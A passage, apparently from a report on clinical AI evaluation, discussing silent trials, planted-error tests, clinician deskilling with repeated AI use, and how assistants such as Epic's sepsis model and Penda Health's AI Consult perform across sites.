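Kwong and colleagues had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so they needed a second one to test it. The repaired model achieved an AUC of about 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns more generally that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

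A silent trial requires a live data feed and a team separate from the clinicians to record the predictions. The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output points to an emergency that nobody has noticed.

The reference standard is often the weak point. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery. The surgeons hadn't seen the predictions, so the AI couldn't influence them, but the trial still measured agreement with surgeons. If the AI found an obstruction that the surgeons missed, it counted as a false alarm.

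A trial that hides the assistant's output also can't show how clinicians would respond to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, hid the output from radiologists, which ruled out automation bias and gave a cleaner measure of the AI. But the hospital still doesn't know how often its clinicians would catch the AI's errors. A silent trial of an assistant that interviews patients can hide only its notes and proposals, because the patient has to take part in the conversation.

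### Recording the clinician's decision first

A hospital that wants clinicians to use the AI's advice can ask them to enter their own decision before they see it. The hospital then has the clinician's initial decision, the AI's proposal and the final decision for each case. Suppose the AI agrees with 80% of initial decisions and 92% of final ones. The ordinary agreement rate, which uses only final decisions, would miss the 12-point increase that comes from clinicians changing their minds. With the initial decisions recorded, the hospital can also check how often those changes were right.

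This takes clinicians' time, though the hospital could do it for a random sample of cases. As Everett's trial showed, the software must also finalize its proposal before it receives the clinician's decision. The design can fail if clinicians put little effort into their first answer because they know help is coming. The comparison then underestimates how well they perform alone and overestimates how much the assistant helps.

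For drafted messages, researchers can instead compare the draft with a physician's reply. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study that did this with 146,000 real conversations. The AI's drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. But the physician's reply is the reference standard in this comparison, so a better draft could score lower for differing from it. Replaying past cases without the AI has fewer problems of this kind but takes more resources.

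### Expert panels

Independent experts can supply the reference standard that a log of accepted and overridden proposals lacks. They need to judge samples of both, because if they judge only the overrides, they will miss the errors that the clinician accepted.

In supervisor A's 1,000 cases, the panel would find that 80 of the 98 overrides were catches and 18 were wrongful. If it then judged 200 of the 902 accepted proposals, it would find about 4 errors on average, which implies about 20 among all 902. Together with the 80 catches, this gives the correct AI error rate of 10% and catch rate of 80%. But most samples of 200 would contain from 1 to 9 errors, so the estimated catch rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 95%. The panel may therefore need to spend most of its time on accepted proposals.

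For developers who use an AI model as a judge to guide changes to another system, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends separate assessors who had no part in developing the judge or choosing the system, and who don't know which system produced the output or how the judge scored it. It also recommends matching each measure to the claim. A panel that rates only overconfidence could approve a change that also reduces correct diagnoses. In a study the paper cites, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to an AI judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

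Blinding doesn't settle how strict the panel should be. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to check possible errors in notes from three AI scribes. Changing only the reviewing model's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human experts may be less sensitive to wording, but they also have to decide how serious a fault must be to count as an error. A hospital comparing two error rates should check that the reviewers had the same instructions.

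### The Cedars-Sinai comparison

Patients at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, first answer about 25 questions in an automated chat. Software from K Health then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician sees the patient by video. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits from the summer of 2024.

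The physician's decisions matched the AI's advice on every point in 262 of the 461 visits (56.8%). Experts judged all 199 other visits and a random sample of 85 matching ones, and Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 461. The experts rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They rated the advice as potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the decisions as potentially harmful in 4.6%.

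The physicians had to scroll down to find the advice, and Zeltzer and colleagues couldn't tell whether they did. Co-senior author Caroline Goldzweig calls this "the major uncertainty of this study" in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025).

The interpretation depends almost entirely on this point. If we count "optimal" and "reasonable" ratings as right, the AI was wrong in about 14% of visits and the physicians in about 21%:

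| Share of visits | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71% | 15% |
| AI wrong | 8% | 5% |

If every physician had read the advice, these figures would imply a catch rate of about 60% and a wrongful override rate of about 18%, so supervision would have made the results worse. If none had read it, nobody would have caught or overridden anything, and the study would be comparing the AI's advice with decisions physicians made using the patient's chat answers, the health record and the video visit.

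Zeltzer and colleagues consider their findings a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care. That's plausible if most physicians never saw the advice. But if they read and rejected it, making it easier to find might do little to improve care.

The ratings also have problems. The experts could tell which recommendations came from the AI by their format. K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the judging. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and physician differed, the first two experts disagreed so much that a third had to join them. The final scores agreed well (0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts recorded many of those scores after discussing the case.

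Shahriar's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a physician's critique of the study, points out that the AI withheld its advice in 133 visits because its confidence was low. The study excluded these visits, 21% of those with complete records. The 77.1% therefore applies only to visits in which the AI gave advice, all of them for symptoms on which it had already done well.

The AI was also at a disadvantage because it gave its advice before the video visit, while the experts could read the transcript of what the patient later told the physician. Some patients changed their story or mentioned something new during the visit. A fairer test would have someone rewrite both sets of recommendations in the same format and give them to experts with no connection to the company. It would also record whether the physician opened the advice.

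### Patient outcomes

Measuring patient outcomes avoids arguments between experts, and *AI as an intervention* argues that evaluations should be designed around those outcomes. Few evaluations are designed this way. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

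One reason is the number of patients required. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed in about 2% of patients, and the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group, many times more than the Kenyan trial had.

Outcomes also reflect the supervised workflow as a whole. To measure outcomes for the AI alone, a hospital would have to let patients receive the AI's unchecked decisions. *AI as an intervention* suggests a silent trial as a compromise, measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. This is safer, but how informative it is depends on the strength of that correlation.

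### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to put known errors into the assistant's output and count how many the clinician corrects. Biro and colleagues did this with their drafted replies, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, a catch rate of about one-third and close to supervisor B's. Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four, and 90% found the drafts trustworthy.

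Four errors are too few to judge an individual. With 20 errors, a clinician like A, who catches 80%, would usually catch 12 to 19, while one like B would usually catch 2 to 10. The test also needs correct proposals, because a clinician who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Wrongful overrides are rare, so reliably telling a rate of 2% from one of 5% takes roughly 600 correct proposals per clinician.

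The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of wrong doses and 20% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 55%, but if 80% of the assistant's real errors are omissions, the true rate is 34%. Omissions, such as any questions that AMIE failed to ask, are hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found the same difficulty outside medicine after planting 100 errors in psychology papers and having AI systems look for them. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

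Experts should also agree that a planted error is worth correcting. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether errors inserted into AI answers would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed on 69.2% of the errors, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance because they answered yes about 80% of the time. Agreement was strong for some types of error, such as wrong doses, and weak for others, such as overconfidence. A hospital should have several experts check its planted errors before using them, but keep enough subtle ones that the test doesn't become too easy.

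Above all, no planted error may reach a patient. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an isolated platform for testing messaging tools away from live records. Clinicians may be more careful there than during a busy clinic. Planting errors in real work would be more realistic, but the hospital would need a separate safeguard to stop every planted error, whatever the clinician decides. The hospital should tell clinicians that tests take place without saying when, and keep the errors rare, because frequent ones would make clinicians unusually suspicious.

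A silent trial measures how often the assistant errs by itself, which a test with planted errors can't do. A hospital that has run both can put *e*, *c* and *v* into the formula for the final error rate and compare the prediction with a blinded audit of finished cases. If the audit finds many more errors than predicted, clinicians may be less careful in ordinary work than in the test, or the real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

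## How results change with repeated use

The formula for the final error rate treats the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *v* as fixed, but both depend on habits that clinicians form as they use the assistant. In the trials by Goh, Qazi and Everett, physicians worked with the AI for little more than an hour. Those results show how physicians respond to an unfamiliar assistant and may not hold once the same physicians have used it every day for six months.

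### Three ways a supervisor changes

A clinician may come to rely on the assistant more if its proposals look fine for several weeks, because checking each one starts to seem like a waste of time. The clinician then overrides fewer wrong proposals and fewer right ones, so *c* and *v* both fall. This is automation bias that develops over weeks rather than within one session.

Clinicians may also stop paying attention to the assistant. When the assistant's output is a warning, this is called alert fatigue. A clinician who has dismissed forty false alarms this month will probably dismiss the next warning unread. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found their AI's sound signal disturbing, and that false markings could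 be exhausting. An inattentive clinician ignores wrong advice as well as right advice, so *c* and *v* both tend to rise.

With repeated use, clinicians may learn when to trust the AI, for example that it handles rashes well but keeps missing drug interactions. If they do, *c* rises and *v* falls. Learning this takes feedback, which medicine often doesn't provide. If a clinician overrides a suggested diagnosis and the patient never comes back, the clinician doesn't find out whether the AI was right.

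The supervised workflow performs like the AI alone if the clinician relies on the AI completely, and like the clinician alone if the clinician is completely indifferent to it. Only learning can make the pair perform better than either would alone. The agreement rate rises with reliance and falls with indifference, but it can rise or fall with learning.

### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate what an assistant does on first use from what months of use do to the clinician. Each effect compares clinicians with different histories at the same time *t*:

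- The **global effect**, *τ*, is the result for clinicians who have always had the AI, minus the result for clinicians who have never had it.
- The **immediate effect**, *δ*, is the result for clinicians who get the AI for the first time at *t*, minus the result for those who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect**, *Δ*, is the result for clinicians who have always had the AI, minus the result for those who get it for the first time at *t*.
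- The **skilling effect**, *λ*, is the result for clinicians who had the AI until *t* and have just lost it, minus the result for those who have never had it.

A negative skilling effect means that clinicians have lost skill. A positive one means that they learned something from the AI and kept it.

Suppose a hospital looks at four such groups in the sixth month after introducing an assistant. The numbers are invented:

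| Clinicians in month six | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 85% |
| Using it for the first time | 90% |
| Have used it since the start | 82% |
| Used it since the start and have just lost it | 79% |

The immediate effect is 90 − 85 = +5 points, the habituation effect is 82 − 90 = −8, and the global effect is 82 − 85 = −3. The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the result for first-time users is added in one and subtracted in the other:

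***τ* = *δ* + *Δ***

If the assistant improved clinicians' performance by the same 5 points when they first used it, a trial in the first week would have measured that benefit, and the hospital would reasonably have bought the assistant. By month six, the hospital's clinicians are performing worse than if they had never had it.

As clinicians rely more on an AI, they could agree with it more often while making more errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. New users catch 70% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct proposals, so their final error rate is 10%. After six months, they catch only 20% of its errors and wrongly override 2.5% of its correct proposals, so their final error rate is 18%. Over the same period, their rate of agreement with the AI rises from 82% to 94%.

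The immediate effect can also be negative and the habituation effect positive, in which case clinicians do worse at first and then learn to use the assistant. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before clinicians use such a tool on actual decisions, or a redesign that makes it easier to learn. If an initial benefit fades, they suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only where clinicians are most likely to find it useful. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews to find out whether clinicians have become too trusting or too dismissive, because this can't be determined from the signs of the effects.

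The benefit of first use can also change, perhaps because winter brings different patients. If it had been 7 points in the first week and 5 in month six, 2 points of the 10-point fall in the global effect, from +7 to −3, would have come from such outside changes and 8 from habituation. Comparing the same clinicians at both times would show only the 10-point total, not how much each cause contributed.

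Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 (18.6%) took explicit steps to deal with changes from repeated exposure. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for the trials and did the first data extraction, and Wang then corrected this item for 36 trials. The median trial had just 28 decisions per person, which might be a day or two of work in a busy clinic.

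### Randomising case by case

In the design by Ben-Michael and colleagues, each clinician sees the AI's advice in some randomly chosen cases but not in others. This is easy to run because the hospital can assign patients by, for example, whether their record number is odd or even. Wang and Baiocchi found that 52 of the 274 trials randomised individual decisions this way.

If clinicians change as they use the AI, comparing a clinician's assisted cases with their unaided ones misrepresents both conditions. A clinician who has the AI for half of the cases gets only partly used to it, so the assisted cases don't show how they would perform with constant use. The AI has also already affected how they handle the unaided cases, which therefore can't stand in for the work of a clinician who had never used it.

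In the invented example, suppose having the AI for half of the cases causes half the habituation and half the loss of skill. Clinicians then get 90 − 4 = 86% of assisted cases right and 85 − 3 = 82% of unaided ones. The benefit measured in the trial is 4 points, although constant use would lower accuracy by 3 points.

Running the trial for longer doesn't fix this. Wang and Baiocchi derived the bias for simple models of growing reliance, alert fatigue and learning, and in all three the average bias over the trial grows with the trial's length. With growing reliance, it approaches

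**−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β***

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, *μ* is the AI's accuracy, and *β* is the eventual increase in the clinician's probability of going along with the AI when it is always on. If the AI is right 90% of the time, half of the cases come with advice and *β* is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points.

A case-by-case trial understates the benefit because relying on the AI helps in this model. The model assumes that clinicians go along with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, which implies that an unaided clinician is never more accurate than an AI that is right more than half the time. In the invented example, clinicians were better than the AI to begin with, so growing reliance did harm and the trial overstated the benefit. A hospital therefore can't correct a case-by-case result by assuming the bias runs in a particular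 direction.

Under alert fatigue, clinicians in the model follow the AI less each time they see it make a mistake, so the trial overstates the benefit. The long-run bias is largest for an AI that is right 75% of the time, because clinicians have fewer reasons to start ignoring a more accurate AI and give up less benefit by ignoring a less accurate one.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start using a new tool at different times, in random order. The double wedge adds clinicians who start with the AI and lose it at different times, some who always have it, and some who never do. In month six, the clinicians scheduled to start using the AI that month would supply the 90% in the table above, and those scheduled to stop would supply the 79%.

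The main drawback is the number of clinicians required. A trial with *T* time periods has 2*T* schedules, so six monthly periods require at least 12 clinicians, and the allocation that Wang and Baiocchi recommend can require more. With only one clinician per schedule, the estimated skilling effect in month six would depend on the one person who stopped that month, and clinicians differ far too much for one person's results to be informative.

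Wang and Baiocchi also simulated how accurately each design estimates the average global effect. With growing reliance and a *β* of 20 points, the double wedge was more accurate than randomising case by case only with about 175 or more clinicians. With a *β* of 5 points, the threshold was about 3,678. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. In smaller trials, the double wedge removes the bias but adds so much noise that its estimate is often further from the true effect than the estimate from case-by-case randomisation.

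A hospital that wants to measure only the global effect can avoid most of this burden by randomly assigning clinicians to have the AI for the whole trial or not at all. If it also wants to measure the other effects, but only at six months, four groups are enough: clinicians who always have the AI, never have it, start using it in month six, or stop using it in month six. The four-group design seems a sensible compromise for a hospital with 40 or 50 clinicians, although it would still detect only large effects.

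The double wedge also requires that clinicians don't influence one another, which is doubtful when they share an office and talk about the new software. Randomising whole clinics would help, but it would take even more people. The AI also has to stay the same throughout. If the vendor updated it in month four, the month-six comparison would be between clinicians used to the old version and clinicians starting with the new one. For the same reason, the method can't evaluate assistants that adapt to each user, as some language models do.

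### Colonoscopy without AI after months of using it

Clinical evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where an AI can mark possible polyps on the video while the endoscopist withdraws the camera. A common quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI in late 2021 for a randomised trial, which switched it on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's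 first 100 procedures after the introduction.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

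The last two rows show how a case-by-case trial could mislead. Someone who saw only the later period would conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points, yet detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists who performed their unaided colonoscopies may have grown used to it.

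#### Other explanations

The 6-point fall isn't quite a skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because the study had no endoscopists who worked without AI throughout. Other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of the unaided cases. Endoscopists may also have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking.

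Detection also fell unevenly, by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres with the highest initial rates but only about 4 and 1 points at the others. Endoscopists at those two centres may have had more skill to lose, but a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

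Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. Sánchez likewise calls the result a signal, by which he means a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

#### Later studies

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial in Norway in which 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

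| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval includes a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because they were gaining ordinary experience over the same period, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

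Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after endoscopists stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the studies used different measures. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so if endoscopists who are used to AI mostly overlook tiny ones, the Norwegian measure would not show the change. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland was stable, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

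A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and that those with high detection rates learned faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the current studies as inconsistent, which seems fair. A loss of skill as large as the one in the Polish study now looks less likely to be typical, but nobody has yet compared endoscopists who use AI with a randomised group who never had it.

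### Why lost skill matters while the AI is still on

If the AI is always available, a hospital might not care how well its clinicians perform without it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians naturally get less practice at tasks a reliable tool does for them and may shift their attention, for example to inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.

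Catching an AI's error usually takes the same skill as doing the task unaided. If the AI doesn't mark a polyp, the endoscopist has to find it without help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, which suggests they may search less widely.

Suppose an AI misses 10% of polyps and the endoscopist accepts all of its correct markings. Suppose also that the polyps it misses are no harder to see than the others, which is probably optimistic. If the endoscopist's unaided detection falls from 70% to 50% of polyps, the results are:

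| | Before the loss of skill | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps the endoscopist finds alone | 70% | 50% |
| Polyps the two find together | 97% | 95% |
| Apparent gain over the endoscopist alone | 27 points | 45 points |
| Polyps the two miss if the AI starts to miss 30% | 9% | 15% |

The supervised score falls by only 2 points, so the hospital may not notice that the endoscopist would now miss half of all polyps without the AI, up from 30%. The AI's measured benefit grows from 27 to 45 points only because the unaided endoscopist has become worse. If the AI later deteriorates, the weaker supervisor misses far more of its errors.

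Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The audits would reveal a loss of skill, but the practice might not prevent one. In the Polish study, endoscopists worked without AI in nearly half of the later colonoscopies, so if the fall in detection was real, that much practice didn't stop it. The audits also need a baseline from before the assistant is introduced, because afterwards the hospital may have no clinicians who have never used it.

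## How results change in a new clinic or hospital

A hospital considering an assistant usually has to rely on results from another site, where the AI worked with a particular group of supervisors. The new hospital would use the same software with different patients, equipment and staff, so the AI error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *v* can all change, often for unrelated reasons.

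### What differs between sites

Differences in records and equipment mostly affect *e*. In the Toronto silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, a change of image file format alone made the AI useless. Language and guidelines affect *e* too. Recommending a drug that the clinic doesn't stock is an error there, even if it would be right in another country.

The supervisors' seniority, workload and time per case mostly affect *c* and *v*. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong risk estimates misled early-stage radiology residents far more often than advanced ones. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report prepared for an American Medical Association meeting, argues that supervision works only if clinicians have the time, information and authority to question the AI's output, and that many current workflows don't consistently provide these.

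Workflow can affect both the AI and the supervisor. At Penda Health, some clinicians used to write up a visit after the patient had gone to collect medication. AI Consult works from the typed notes, so its advice could be correct but come too late. Shorter notes would also give it less information.

### When the AI and the supervision both get worse

Suppose that at the original site the AI errs in 5% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of its errors. At the new site, the AI might err in 12% of cases, the catch rate might fall to 50%, or both might happen. With a wrongful override rate of 1% throughout, the formula gives these final error rates:

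| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate 5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| AI error rate 12% | 3.3% | 6.9% |

The worse AI alone adds 1.3 percentage points to the final error rate, and the weaker supervision alone adds 1.5. When both happen, the rate is 6.9%, compared with about 4.8% if the two effects just added up. The other 2.1 points arise because the AI makes 7 more errors per 100 cases, and the weaker supervisors miss an extra 30% of those.

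The final error rate would be 3.3% with the worse AI and 3.5% with the weaker supervision, so a hospital that knew only this rate could hardly tell which of the two it needed to improve. The agreement rate would fall from 95.1% at the original site to 89.5% with the worse AI, but rise to 96.6% with the weaker supervision. If both got worse, however, the agreement rate would be 93.1%, only 2 points below the original, even though the final error rate would have more than tripled.

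The two changes may not be independent either, since clinicians who see more mistakes at the new site may become more careful.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool that did worse than expected at new sites is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before a 2021 external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and several later ones, found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the standard threshold caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of alerts were correct.

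One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A clinician who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the clinician's judgment. That contribution would change at a hospital where clinicians order antibiotics earlier or later.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

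| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, but its performance still differed between sites after tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only large academic centres with more complex patients.

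The last row of the table shows how workflow affects results. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. The study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count them as missed, the model at the 60% threshold catches only about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

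Case mix also changes how often alerts are right. In Oregon, 6.4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model correctly left 88% of those without sepsis unflagged. At MetroHealth, only 1.8% had sepsis. If the model had flagged the same shares of patients with and without sepsis there, about 8% of flagged patients would have had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. Clinicians would have seen about eleven false alarms for each correct one, and might well have stopped reading the alerts.

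Even these figures depend partly on clinicians. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy. However, sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was limited. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

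### AI Consult in Nairobi

The hospitals in the Epic studies differed in many ways at once. Penda Health's experience with AI Consult is useful because Penda changed how it introduced the tool while its clinics stayed much the same.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, so 57 had it and 49 didn't. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year as supervised interns. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

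| Relative reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the later period, the tool prevented a treatment error in about 7 of every 100 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. That left a lot of room for improvement, and a clinic with fewer errors would have less.

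#### How Penda introduced it

In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to encourage them to act on it. Red alerts, which mark the most serious concerns, remained unresolved almost as often as in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach others and told clinicians how they ranked on the share of visits that ended with a red alert. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed around 40% in the comparison group.

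Korom and colleagues take the larger error reductions in the later period as evidence that the coaching mattered. It probably did, but Penda was also repairing the software during the first month. Responses had become slow, some alerts called for tests the clinics didn't offer, and red alerts weren't always visible. The study can't separate the effects of the coaching and the repairs. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors overlap, running from −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and from 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards.

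The physicians judged only what clinicians had written, and a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by writing more. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. When two OpenAI models, rather than physicians, rated the notes, the measured reductions in treatment errors were larger (19.1% and 21.5%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may arise because a language model was already assessing the notes during the visit. Physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits that ended with a green signal for treatment.

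Acting on the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit adds about 1.7 hours to the day. Clinicians at a busier clinic might not have that time and might dismiss the alerts instead.

#### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began their randomised trial in the same network, with 103 clinicians and an almost identical tool. This time nobody received incentives to use it. The difference in treatment failure, described in the first section, was not significant. However, the adjusted odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit.

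Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the AI's advice and the clinician's response separately. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

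For red alerts, the main weakness seems to have been how clinicians responded rather than what the AI advised, so a more accurate model would have done little to fix it. But the review covered only cases in which the AI raised an alarm, so it can't show how many serious problems the AI missed.

Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. If they had learned from it, the measured difference between the groups would be smaller than the tool's real effect. Korom and colleagues found signs of learning. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but hardly changed among those without it.

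Estimates for 14 of the trial's 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weak evidence that the benefit was consistent, because there were only about 12 treatment failures per clinic, and the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. All 16 were also urban clinics run by Penda, a private company that regularly audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards of care, which have more errors to prevent. That's possible, but such clinics may also lack the people Penda had to fix the software and coach clinicians.

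### Ambient notes

The setting more obviously affects ambient tools, which draft a note from a recording of the visit. Biro and colleagues list background noise, accents and several people speaking at once as causes of transcription errors. Invented or unsupported statements more often come from the language model that turns the transcript into a note. Knowing this could help a new clinic find the cause of its errors. If most of the errors are misheard words, a better microphone may help, but it won't stop the model from describing an examination that never took place.

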